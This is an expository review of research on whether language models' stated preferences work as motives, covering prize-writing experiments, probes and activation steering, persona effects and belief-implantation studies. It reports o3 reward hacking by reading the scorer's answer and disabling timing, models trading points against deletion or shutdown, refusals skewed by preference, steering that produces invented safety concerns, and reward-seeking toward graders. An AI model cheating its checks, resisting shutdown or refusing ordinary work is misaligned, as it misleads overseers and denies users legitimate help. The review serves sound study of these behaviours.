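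## Whether a model acts on what it ranks highly

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a model that picked the shorter list had to complete it, but it gave up nothing by picking that list. If a model's ranking of outcomes reflects its motivations, the model should also put some effort into getting the outcomes it ranks highest. Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* by offering models highly ranked outcomes as prizes for good writing.

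### Writing for a prize

Zhou and Ackerman tested seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices between outcomes, using Mazeika and colleagues' method. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. On average the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and English translations of Chinese passages.

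Each test used two prompts that were identical except for the prize. Both told the model that it was in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its text won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one prompt and from the bottom third in the other. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, gave saving 60 humans a utility of 3.23 and saving one jellyfish −2.17. If it wants to save the humans more than it wants to save the jellyfish, and believes that a better essay is more likely to win, it has a reason to write a better essay when the prize is saving the humans.

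Three other language models compared the two texts without information about the prizes, and voted for the better one or for a tie. The table leaves out ties and gives the average across models and tasks, with 95% confidence intervals.

| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first prompt's text won |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked prize | Low-ranked prize | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) |
| Highly ranked prize | Treatment at a children's hospital | 48.6% (45.7–51.4) |
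| Hospital prize, plus an instruction to make every effort | Hospital prize only | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) |
| Hospital prize, with the model described as "world-class" | Hospital prize, with the model described as "skilled" | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) |
| Harmful outcome | Competition with no prize | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) |

The first row, the main result, summarises 8,400 comparisons. More than half were ties, and the rest split almost evenly. Zhou and Ackerman also found no reliable advantage for the highly ranked prize in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. This is weaker evidence than the overall average, because with so many ties and a strict correction for making 28 comparisons, a typical combination would have needed a win rate of roughly 64% to show a reliable advantage. The overall average is consistent with an advantage of at most about 3.6 percentage points, less than a seventh of the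 effect of the effort instruction.

### What the other comparisons rule out

A result near 50% might have occurred because the models always write these texts equally well, or because the judges can't tell good ones from slightly better ones. Both explanations are unlikely, since the effort instruction improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations. Essays written with this instruction were about 17 words longer on average and used rarer words. A separate language model also rated their arguments as deeper, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

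The models evidently did not ignore what the prompt said about a sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman offered to fund harmful things that developers have probably trained models not to assist with, such as work on biological weapons. Some models refused. Even after the researchers removed the refusals, the remaining texts were worse than those from a competition with no prize.

The paper loosely describes all of these cues as "motivating" the models. Calling a model "world-class" instead of "skilled" gives it nothing to gain, and may just lead it to write as it expects a world-class essayist would. The controls are still enough for the experiment because they show that the quality of the writing can change and that the judges notice.

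### From a missing incentive to a missing desire

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these rankings don't identify desires that motivate models in the way that equivalent preferences motivate people and animals. The reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. If a model desires one outcome more than another, it will tend to work harder for the first when good work makes that outcome more likely.
2. The models could have written better, and the judges would have noticed.
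3. The models took account of the outcomes in the prompts.
4. They wrote no better for outcomes they had ranked highly.
5. So the rankings don't show what the models desire.

They add that apparently misaligned preferences found this way aren't necessarily a safety concern. They suggest that the model may lack the feelings that would accompany such preferences in a person.

One objection to the second step is that the models were already writing about as well as they could. Zhou and Ackerman reply with the second row of the table. Highly ranked prizes produced no better writing than the hospital prize, but the effort instruction easily did. So the models could have written better for the highly ranked prizes and didn't. This reply is weakest for translation, where the effort instruction won only 61.8% of the time. It also doesn't extend to tasks with right answers. The researchers had first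 tried standard tests of mathematics, science and coding, where urging models to try harder didn't raise their scores. On one coding test, models solved 57.7% of problems for a highly ranked prize, 59.5% for a low-ranked one and 57.3% for none.

Even in the writing tasks, a model could have room to improve without seeing a reason to. Developers train assistants to give users what they request. "Use the maximum care" changes the request, and a model might respond by writing something longer and more elaborate. A prize doesn't change the request, so if the model thinks its first attempt is as good an essay as the user wants, it may not expect further polishing to improve its chances of winning.

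Perhaps the models also doubted that anyone would save 60 people because of an essay. The researchers reply that harmful outcomes, presented in the same kind of prompt, did change the writing. They add that models that reasoned before answering rarely expressed suspicion and more often treated the offer as real. The second point seems stronger to me, because a model could be reluctant to help with biological weapons even in a story it knows to be fiction.

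A model's effort may also not reveal its motives. A surgeon can operate with equal care on patients she likes and patients she dislikes, but still choose to have dinner only with the ones she likes. Training that rewards good work on every request could similarly make the quality of a model's work independent of what it wants, while its wants still affect which tasks it chooses or what advice it gives. Zhou and Ackerman can reply that harmful outcomes did lower the quality of the work, so the two aren't completely independent. But training may have caused this exception by discouraging models from helping with harm, without teaching them to work harder for a good cause.

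The harmful outcomes also pose a problem for the conclusion, because Zhou and Ackerman chose them as likely targets of training and not from the models' rankings. If the models would have ranked biological weapons at the very bottom, a ranking that included them would have predicted some of the models' behaviour. There is a hint of this in the main experiment, where the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps in utility between the two prizes had the highest win rate, 57.3%. Zhou and Ackerman attribute this to political policies, where models seem to have written worse for the policies they ranked lowest. Across the whole range, however, larger gaps didn't reliably bring more wins.

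An experimenter could distinguish a trained reluctance from a more general aversion by offering prizes that are bad in unfamiliar ways, such as replacing every novel in a town's library with old telephone directories. If a model ranks this prize low and writes badly when offered it, the ranking predicts behavior that training on harmful requests doesn't easily explain.

The experiment gives good evidence that these seven models don't treat the outcomes they rank highly as incentives to write well. It is weaker evidence that the models have no desire for those outcomes, since a desire could affect behaviour other than writing. Zhou and Ackerman acknowledge that preferences they didn't measure might matter in settings they didn't test, and that cost kept them from testing the latest frontier models.

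### Advice, refusals and test scores

A ranking can also do harm even if it doesn't reflect a desire. If someone asks a model where to send their money and the model answers from its ranking, the money goes to whichever option it ranked highest.

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that models' donation advice closely matched their stated preferences. The team asked five unnamed frontier models which they preferred among 72 donation recipients, two at a time. In separate conversations, it asked which of two recipients a user should donate to. The rankings from the two questions were nearly identical, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. When the team asked the models to divide a hypothetical $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91.

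This shows that the rankings carry over to a practical question, but the two questions are very similar. A model that thinks one charity does more good might name it in both cases without being motivated to help it. The prompt for pairs of recipients also included a statement that the user understood the decision was subjective. The team acknowledges that this may have given the models implicit permission to use their own preferences.

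Refusals are more interesting, because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. Slama and colleagues counted how many times they had to repeat a request for donation advice before the model gave a usable answer. All five models refused more often when the request involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. Three of the models also gave different reasons for refusing. They described the choice as personal in 96–99% of refusals about their most preferred recipients, but in only 51–61% of refusals about their least preferred, where they cited their own neutrality more often.

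A user who received one of those appeals to neutrality couldn't know that the model was less likely to refuse for a recipient it liked. But the model could show this pattern without trying to keep money from anyone. Training it to be wary of controversial organisations could make it both rank them lower and refuse to discuss them.

The team also ran a test closer to Zhou and Ackerman's, in which the models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages for a user who would donate the winnings from correct answers to a named recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one showed signs of the opposite, and two showed no relationship. The effects were tiny. One model's accuracy was 88.9% for its least preferred recipients and 89.5% for its most preferred, a difference of about 64 correct answers out of 9,427. The team found no effect on harder tasks in which the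 models used tools, but it tested only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small effect.

Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for why the rankings predict advice so much better than performance. Training to be helpful may override the preferences whenever there is a task to complete, in which case they could still affect behavior where that training is weaker or the task is ambiguous. The preferences may instead be shallow associations picked up in training, which are enough to produce a consistent answer but not to affect much else. The experiments don't show which explanation is right. The researchers also asked the models for as little reasoning as possible, so the results mostly concern quick responses and provide little evidence about whether a model would deliberately plan around its preferences.

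### Asking models how motivated they are

Some evidence seems to support the view that models' reports reflect motives. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. The models gave fairly stable answers when asked again. They tended to rate coding tasks high and repetitive tasks, such as counting to a billion, low.

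In separate sessions, the models chose between two tasks. When a model chose the same task both times, it had rated that task an average of 12 points higher than the other. The team told the models to pick a task and do it, but stopped each response once the model had chosen, so these models never started the work, unlike those in *AI Revealed Preferences*.

Ratings also correlated with how well the models did each task (0.33 to 0.41) and with how much effort they seemed to make, both as judged by a language model. But the tasks differed, and the ratings partly reflect the fact that a language model can't do some of them or isn't allowed to. When Nahum and colleagues asked about separate components of motivation, a factor that combined mastery with lack of fear correlated at 0.80 with the overall rating. If a model's ratings depend on what it can do, it will rate counting to a billion low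 and then do it badly, even if it has no motives at all. Zhou and Ackerman avoid this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only what the model would achieve by doing it well.

Nahum and colleagues added short prefixes to the tasks. In one they promised the model a $1,000 reward, and in another they told it that the task was probably too hard and there was no point in trying. Models became more likely to choose a task with the reward attached, and strongly avoided the one described as futile. Discouraging prefixes also reliably made the models' work worse. Encouraging prefixes raised the models' reported motivation every time, but improved their work only for some models and some prefixes.

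This resembles the asymmetry in Zhou and Ackerman's results, where harmful outcomes made the writing worse but attractive ones didn't improve it. The discouraging prefix is also hard to tell apart from an instruction, so a model that reads "there is no point in trying hard" and then does less may just be complying.

The models may also be imitating people when they rate their motivation. Nahum and colleagues asked human participants how motivated a typical person would be to do 60 of the tasks, and the participants' answers had a correlation of 0.47 with the models' ratings. The models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter. Participants expected people to be keen to do this, but not a language model, which can't do the physical work.

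### Points against deletion

None of these tests requires a model to give up something to get what it ranks highly. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had models play a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The prompt included an instruction to maximise points, but also a penalty for choosing 3, such as shutdown, deletion or a loss of computing power, rated from 0 to 10 in severity. In one version, choosing 2 instead earned the model free time. A model that cares about both points and survival should choose 3 when the threat is negligible and switch as the threat grows.

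A few models did this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the risk of deletion up to about the middle of the scale and then stopped choosing 3. Claude Opus 4.1 stopped as soon as there was any risk of deletion, but ignored nearly everything else, including shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up points gradually as the threatened restrictions on its abilities became more severe. Mikaelson and colleagues found a coherent trade-off in only 5 of 48 combinations of model and penalty, and no trade-off at all in 26.

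The figure of 5 probably understates how often models responded sensibly. To count as coherent, a model's choices had to move in one direction at every step of the scale, and the team sampled only 50 answers per step. If a model chose 3 in 48 of 50 answers at one level and 49 at the next, before dropping to zero, that one extra answer could disqualify it. GPT-4o went from always taking the points to never taking them as the threat of deletion grew, but the team still classed this as a weak trade-off because the change wasn't smooth enough.

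A failure to switch is also ambiguous. The prompt told the model to maximise points, so a model that kept choosing 3 may have been following instructions even if it preferred another option. A model that did avoid deletion may have done so only to stay in the game and earn more points. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this by telling models that it was the final round, and report that the results didn't fit a purely strategic explanation. In any case, the penalties existed only in the prompt, so these are trade-offs between described outcomes.

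*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to direct questions and used them to predict the same models' choices in games. It compared predictions with play only in final rounds, where players have no future moves to plan for, so poor planning couldn't explain wrong predictions. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would make for itself. The size of their errors on the partner's earnings and on environmental damage varied by game and model.

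### Condemning what one does

So far the question has been whether models pursue what they rank highly. They can also do things that they say they are against.

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, looked for gaps between the values models state and the actions they choose, across 56 values, 12 countries and 11 topics. A model first said how far it agreed with a value in a given setting, such as health in Nigeria. It then chose between two actions, one expressing the value and one going against it. In the Nigerian health setting, GPT-4o mini disagreed with the value of social power but picked the action that expressed it. Another action in the dataset that expresses social power is choosing the family's health care provider and making sure that everyone complies.

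The study's main measure of agreement between values and actions was 0.564 for GPT-4o mini, the best of the models tested, and 0.179 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The measure is an F1 score, and because of how Shen and colleagues coded the answers, it appears to ignore every case in which a model endorsed a value and also picked the matching action. Across all cases, GPT-4o mini's stated values and chosen actions conflicted in 1,144 of 7,392, or 15.5%, rather than the almost half that its score might suggest. The actions were also answers to multiple-choice questions, so each conflict is between two of the model's answers.

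A more serious example comes from programming tests. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes cheating by several models, mainly OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast routine for a graphics chip. Its program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already worked out, and returned that. It also disabled the mechanism the scorer needed to time it properly. METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" each time.

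o3 didn't always condemn its cheating, and on some tasks it reliably defended it as what the user wanted. METR found cheating in only 0.7% of runs on its larger set of tasks, but it was more than 43 times as common on a set where the model could often see how the scoring worked. On one task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

A judgement internalist would expect o3's "no" to come with at least a slight motivation not to cheat. METR's attempts to dissuade the model give little sign of one. On a task where o3 often cheated, telling it to solve the task in the intended way or not to cheat made almost no difference. When METR described the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts, though METR notes that this description was contrived enough for the model to see through.

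o3 answered "no" after it had produced its plan, so the answer doesn't show that it was thinking about the user's wishes while planning. It does show that o3 could recognise the problem when asked, so we can't safely assume that a model that can identify cheating will avoid it. It is less clear why o3 cheated. It received no reward for its scores in METR's tests, but METR suggests that it had learned to exploit scoring systems in training and that the behaviour carried over. The cheating could be a habit, or o3 could have had a motive to score well that outweighed everything else.

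METR published these findings in June 2025, and they don't establish whether current models would still cheat and then admit that users didn't want it. *DelegationBench* found a gap between judging and acting in a newer model, but it concerned asking permission, not cheating. A drop in obvious cheating wouldn't answer this question either, because METR warns that punishing models for cheating that a monitor detects may teach them to cheat more subtly. The same training could teach a model to say "yes" when asked whether its plan is what the user wanted. Its judgements and actions would then agree, and its developers would lose a useful warning.

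## Representations of value inside a model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can study its internal states instead of relying on what it writes. They can look for an evaluative representation, a state that encodes how favourable something is to the model in its present context. If changing such a state changes what the model picks, that is evidence of a motive that a questionnaire can't provide.

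### How a probe reads a number

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Google's Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers and 5,376 numbers per token. A linear probe turns one of these lists, $h$, into a single score:

$$\hat{u} = w \cdot h + b$$

To train a probe, a researcher collects the activations for many texts along with the quantity $u$ that the probe should predict for each. The researcher then finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

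$$\sum_i (u_i - w \cdot h_i - b)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The last term penalizes large weights to keep the probe from fitting noise in the sample. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. The weights define a direction in activation space, and moving $h$ in that direction raises the score.

A toy model with two activations shows why an accurate probe may have found something the model doesn't use. The first activation is 1 for a maths task and 0 for anything else, and later layers use it to pick maths tasks. The second counts the digits in the task, and later layers ignore it. Since maths tasks have more digits, a probe could put all its weight on the digit count and still predict the model's choices well, even though increasing that activation would never change a choice.

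*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, distinguishes three things a researcher might show about a quantity. The quantity is weakly decodable if a probe for it works on new data of the same kind. It is strongly decodable if the same probe still works after someone changes the input, for example by telling the robot to fetch a blue bowl instead of a red mug. It is steerable if adding the probe's direction to the activations changes the model's behavior in the way a real change in the quantity would.

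Steering a model along a probe's direction can fail even when the probe decodes perfectly. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe recovered the true answer every time, although the model never gave that answer to a rival. Small pushes along the probe's direction had no consistent effect on the model's answers. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that on medical questions, a probe's confidence about a case was uncorrelated with how much steering changed the answer (r = −0.002).

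### A probe for which task the model will pick

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for an evaluative representation in Gemma-3-27B and the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. Their 6,000 tasks included real users' requests, competition maths and requests for help with harmful things. They gave the model two tasks at a time and had it choose one to complete. From these choices they fitted a utility for each task, using Mazeika and colleagues' method. They then ran the tasks through the model one at a time and trained a probe to predict each task's utility from the activations just before the reply. Because those activations come from a single task, the probe can't work by comparing the options.

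On tasks the probe was not trained on, its scores correlated with the fitted utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. A probe could do well just by recognising topics, because Gemma's utilities are high for maths and fiction and low for harmful requests. The team therefore trained probes on 13 topics and tested them on a fourteenth. For comparison, they trained a probe on the output of a text encoder, a model that turns texts into lists of numbers. The probes on Gemma and Qwen did better than the encoder probe, and the gap was larger when the topic was new.

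An earlier post, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, used a tiny encoder for comparison, which reached a correlation of only 0.35 on new topics, against 0.82 for Gemma. After a commenter called this unfair, the team adopted a much larger encoder as a more demanding comparison. It almost matched the 0.63 reached by Gemma before its training as an assistant. Much of the signal is therefore available to systems that have no obvious preferences about tasks.

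A more informative test keeps the task the same and changes what the model prefers. The team showed Gemma matched harmful and harmless requests, each with a reply already filled in, and read the probe at the end of the reply. Harmful requests scored 4.52 standard deviations below harmless ones. The team then added a prompt telling Gemma that it was Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. Harmful requests now scored 1.15 standard deviations above harmless ones. The encoder's scores didn't reverse when it read the same prompts.

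This reversal occurred only on Gemma at the end of the filled-in reply. At the end of the user's message on Gemma, and at both places on Qwen, the gap shrank towards zero without changing sign. At the end of the user's message, the encoder separated harmful from harmless requests better than the probe did.

Subtler changes gave more consistent results. The team wrote ten-sentence biographies that differed in one sentence, such as whether the character was fascinated or bored by TED talks on AI. When they compared the two versions, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. They also told the model that it loved cheese and found maths tedious, or the reverse, and offered it maths problems about cheese. Although these prompts don't determine whether the model should take the problem, changes in the probe's score still correlated with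 changes in how often the model took it (r = 0.88).

### From a weak push to near-total control

To steer Gemma's choices, Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to the layer 23 activations on the words of one task and subtracted it on the words of the other. They changed the activations by up to 6% of their average size. Gemma picked a task about 1% of the time when they subtracted the direction on its words and 99% of the time when they added it. Changing the activations on only one of the two tasks had about half the effect. The team chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, so the exact range is exploratory, but that choice could hardly produce an effect this large.

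At the layers the team compared, steering changed Qwen's choices by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 for Gemma at the same strength, even though the probe predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's (0.946 against 0.874). Much stronger steering barely increased the effect. The Qwen test used only ten pairs of tasks, and the team suspects that steering works differently on models like Qwen, which use only some of their parts to process each token.

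The earlier post had reported a much weaker effect on Gemma as well. Steering changed the probability of choosing a task by about 17 percentage points at most, even though the team had picked pairs on which Gemma was undecided. The later experiments suggest that the team had steered too late in the network. The post used a probe from layer 31, where preferences are easy to read. When the team tried 20 layers, steering worked best between layers 17 and 26 and had little effect beyond layer 35.

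In another experiment that helps to explain this, the team gave Gemma two tasks in one order, copied the activations from the end of the user's message, and pasted them into a run with the order reversed. Up to layer 24, this almost never changed which task Gemma picked, but between layers 28 and 34 it did so more than half the time. By then Gemma seems to have stored its choice at the end of the message, so altering the activations on the tasks themselves comes too late to change it.

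Steering shows that the direction can control a choice, but Gemma can also choose without it. When Gilg and colleagues deleted the direction from every token, Gemma's usual choice stayed the same for 98–99% of pairs. Deleting a random direction changed between 4% and 25% of choices. They think the computation is probably spread over many other directions. They claim only to have found *a* direction that predicts and controls preferences, not the state that normally produces them.

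### A motive or a judgement

Steering along the direction controls Gemma's choices, which is consistent with the direction encoding a motive. But the same direction also separates true claims from false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations on facts that Gemma knows. A motive doesn't easily explain this, because Gemma has no obvious reason to want a true claim such as "sharks are fish" to be true. The direction might instead encode correctness in general, for both claims and tasks, and Gemma might pick whichever task seems like the right one to do. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) describes an axis of this kind. It encodes both what a model treats as good and what it accepts as true, and steering along it leads the model to construct reasons for the resulting judgment, even when this makes the model less accurate.

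In some of Gilg and colleagues' other experiments, steering also seemed to change how Gemma judged what it read, even though it wasn't choosing between tasks. They hid an ethical problem in a long business request, such as a finance chief who wants to tip off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. Steering on that passage stopped Gemma from raising the problem. When they replaced the problem with a routine detail and steered in the opposite direction, Gemma reported nonexistent ethical problems 49% of the time, compared with 2% when they steered on a neutral passage elsewhere in the request.

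The direction seems closer to approval, or what the character would go along with, than to a belief about what is true, and this holds for both claims and tasks. When Gemma plays a compulsive liar, the scores reverse, and false claims score 1.84 standard deviations above true ones. A belief about what is true shouldn't reverse this way, because a liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid telling it. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the true answer remained readable in a model that answered falsely.

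Stampe and Oddie think that desiring something means that it seems good to you, so they might count this approval as a desire. The choice experiments don't establish that it is a motivation, because Gemma could get a task only by naming it. The experiments also don't show that Gemma would work harder for something it approves of, and the models in Zhou and Ackerman's writing competitions didn't do so.

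Another possible explanation is that the direction tracks how well a task complies with the prompt. The Damien Kross prompt tells Gemma to enjoy harm, so harmful tasks fit it better and score higher. Gilg and colleagues reply that they could steer Damien Kross into choosing harmless tasks. If the direction tracked compliance, a positive push should have favoured the harmful task wherever they applied it, but it favoured whichever task they applied it to. They had also trained the probe without any such prompt. In open-ended conversation, strong pushes, whether positive or negative, made Gemma refuse ordinary requests. Negative pushes led it to invent safety concerns, and positive ones led it to turn down work as beneath it.

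This is a good reply to the idea that the direction tracks obedience to a character description, but Gilg and colleagues accept that it doesn't rule out every explanation based on instructions or on how much a task stands out. A commenter on the earlier post had similarly suggested that the probe might detect what the answer is likely to be about. That would explain the choices between tasks, since Gemma would complete whichever task stood out more. It fits less well with the invented ethical problems, because if a negative push made a passage stand out less, Gemma should have had less to say about it.

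### Whose preference it is

If a prompt can reverse how Gemma scores harmful requests, it is unclear whose preferences the probe measures. Gilg and colleagues tested whether the helpful assistant's preferences are still present when Gemma plays another character, such as Damien Kross. They trained probes on one character and applied them to another. If the assistant's preferences were always present, the probes' errors should lean towards the assistant. The errors leaned more towards the character the probe was trained on, and no more towards the assistant than towards several other characters.

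The characters do seem to share some of the model's internal representation of value. The team compared the assistant with six other characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and Damien Kross. For all 42 ordered pairs, a probe trained on one character predicted the other's utilities better than assuming the two had the same preferences. Steering along the assistant's probe direction also changed the choices of every character. In open-ended answers, positive steering raised Damien Kross's score for evil from 3.1 to 4.9 on a scale that starts at 1, while the assistant's score stayed at the bottom of the scale. The direction therefore seems to represent something like "what this character favours", which varies by character, rather than good or evil.

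How far this sharing extends is uncertain. An earlier abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* described the representation as "largely shared across personas", while the October 2026 version says that some preference information transfers. When the team retrained Qwen to be a sadist instead of prompting it to act as one, a probe trained on the assistant had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, compared with 0.71 for a probe trained on the sadist itself. Transfer was better for milder characters that other researchers had trained into a small Llama model. A developer who monitors a model with a probe trained on its assistant persona could therefore miss the model's preferences after further training changes it.

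Gemma's direction might encode knowledge of what its current character wants, and affect behaviour because the model tends to act in character. Similarly, an actor playing Iago uses his knowledge of what Iago wants to choose his gestures, but doesn't himself want Othello ruined. The actor also has a life outside the theatre, where he acts on his own wishes. If a model is always playing some character, its knowledge of what the character wants may affect its behaviour in all the ways a desire would.

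This is one reason Gilg and colleagues think that personas are more likely than models to be welfare subjects, since being a welfare subject seems to require broadly consistent preferences. They stress that their experiments don't test for welfare or consciousness. A reading taken while a model plays one character may not predict its behaviour when it plays another.

### Steering with emotions

Gilg and colleagues fitted their probe to choices and then used it to change choices. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic also found directions that affect preferences, but they used no preference data to find them. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions.

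They then gave the model every pair of 64 activities, in both orders, asked which it would prefer, and gave each activity an Elo rating. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Ratings tended to be higher for activities whose descriptions activated the "blissful" direction more strongly (r = 0.71) and lower for those that activated the "hostile" direction more strongly (r = −0.74).

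Steering the model with "blissful" on half of the activities raised their ratings by an average of 212 points. For an activity that had a 50% chance of being picked over another, an increase of that size raises the chance to about 77% if the other's rating stays the same. Steering with "hostile" lowered ratings by 303 points, which reduces a 50% chance to about 15%. Across 35 emotions, the better an emotion predicted the model's preferences, the more steering with it tended to change them (r = 0.85).

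These preferences are self-reported, since the model never had to carry out an activity. The pushes were also much stronger than those on Gemma, at half the average size of the activations and across several layers. The results show that the model's assessment of an activity affects whether it says it would prefer that activity. But Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion directions reflect whatever is relevant to the current or next phrase, rather than a lasting mood of the assistant. For example, the "terrified" direction becomes more active when a cheerful user writes that all their pain has gone after a dangerous dose of Tylenol and asks for more, although nobody in the conversation has expressed fear. The model could still keep track of a lasting state by attending to earlier tokens.

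*Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* (Hong, 2026) repeated the study on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The correlations with preference were almost the same, at 0.70 for "content" and −0.71 for "hostile". But steering mostly moved ratings in the opposite direction from the one expected. "Content" lowered them by 4.6 points, "hostile" raised them by 0.7, and only 3 of 35 emotions had the expected effect. Hong argues that positive emotions made Llama reject unsafe activities more strongly, which lowered the average, and treats the consistent reversal as evidence of a causal link. However, a 4.6-point shift changes a 50% chance of being chosen by less than one percentage point. The experiment reproduces the correlation between emotion directions and preferences much better than the effect of steering on preferences.

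### Signals for judging and signals for choosing

A probe can also predict "preferences" that have nothing to do with what the model will do. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, used probes to get better verdicts from models that compare other people's texts. Their method works as follows:

1. Show the model two texts and ask which is better in some respect, such as coherence.
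2. Add a sentence saying that the better text is Choice 1, and record the activations on its last token. Do the same with Choice 2.
3. From each set of activations, subtract the average for all sentences ending that way. This removes the effect of the words "1" and "2" themselves.
4. Take the difference between the two. What remains should mostly reflect which of the two sentences agrees with what the model knows.
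5. Train a probe to predict human raters' verdicts from these differences or, without any verdicts, use the direction in which the differences vary most.

On a set of chatbot answers, both kinds of probe matched the majority verdict of human raters with an F1 score of about 0.8. Across six other datasets and models from four families, the probes that used no human verdicts beat asking the model directly in all but one case. A model's activations can therefore contain a better assessment of a text than the model's written answer does.

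Maiya and colleagues judge a probe by how well it agrees with people, while Gilg and colleagues judge it by how well it agrees with the model's own choices, whether or not people would approve of them. The first probe may therefore detect an evaluative belief, and the second a motivation. Although the probes were trained differently, they could still detect the same state, because a helpful assistant mostly picks tasks that people would also call good.

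Steering alone also won't distinguish a signal for judging from one that drives the model's choices. Steering a signal for judging would probably change the verdict the model writes, which is also a change in behavior. An experimenter needs a case in which the model's verdict differs from its choice. The slacker from Gilg and colleagues' study could provide one, because it hates effort and likes questions such as whether sharks are mammals. Offered that question and a difficult proof, it might say that the proof is more worthwhile but answer the question about sharks.

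A signal for judging should score the proof higher than the shark question, and altering it should change which task the slacker calls worthwhile. If the signal is for choosing, it should score the shark question higher, and altering it should change which task the slacker does without changing how it rates the proof. If every alteration changes both the rating and the choice, the probe may have mixed two signals, or the model may use one signal for both purposes. The same comparison would work for the car-selling model. If altering a direction changes how highly the model rates honesty but never whether it mentions the accident, the direction is a signal for judging, no matter how accurately a probe can read it.

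## Testing motives by changing a model's beliefs

Steering acts directly on a model's activations. An experimenter can also change a model's beliefs without changing its motives. For example, the car-selling model might learn how customers understand "no open issues". A model that wants customers to have true beliefs should then avoid the phrase, while one that only has a high opinion of honesty may rate the phrase as less honest but keep using it.

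Changing a model's beliefs about its grader allows a similar test of whether the model wants to do what its developers intend or wants a high score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these motives by teaching models false beliefs about what graders reward. The researchers came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies scheming in AI systems. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. Graders include whatever scores the model in training or tests, and monitors that watch it after release.

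### Making a model believe something false

The easiest way to change a belief is to put a claim in the prompt. In one of the team's tests, a user asked for an odd number while a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even ones. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 (a copy saved near the end of training) answered 4. But models often distrust such claims. GPT-5.5 thought a conflict between a user and a grader was a test, and wrote its code the way the user liked. In another transcript, a model's decision to side with users looked like loyalty to them, but the model said it chose this because graders would reward it.

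Højmark and colleagues therefore used synthetic document finetuning. A language model writes thousands of articles, memos and papers set in a world where some claim is true, and the model under study then trains to predict their text. The claim doesn't need to appear in the test.

This training may only teach a model to repeat the claim, not to believe it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model on documents in which bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They then checked whether it used the false figure in tasks that didn't ask about it, such as writing code for a smart oven. Models that only read a false claim in their prompt also used it in such tasks, but often gave it up when another model argued against it. Models trained on documents usually kept it, except when it contradicted basic knowledge. One model trained on the false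 claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

An implanted belief can guide a model in one setting and have no effect in another, so if a model's behaviour doesn't change after the training, the experimenter has to ask whether the model lacks the motive or has failed to apply the belief.

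### Why one belief is not enough

Suppose the documents say that graders give higher scores to code with list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, than to code with explicit loops. The model then starts to write more comprehensions. It may be doing this to get higher scores. It may also have inferred that users like comprehensions and be writing them to please users. Or the documents may have made it more likely to use comprehensions just by mentioning them.

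This kind of inference, which the team calls belief transfer, spoiled the early experiments. The team had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then finetuned it on documents saying that EU law required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must want to comply with EU law, and switched to comprehensions. The models changed their style by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the change didn't reveal whom a model was trying to please.

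The team's solution was to give the grader an opponent. One copy of a model trains on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. A second copy trains on documents in which the preferences are swapped. The grader gap is

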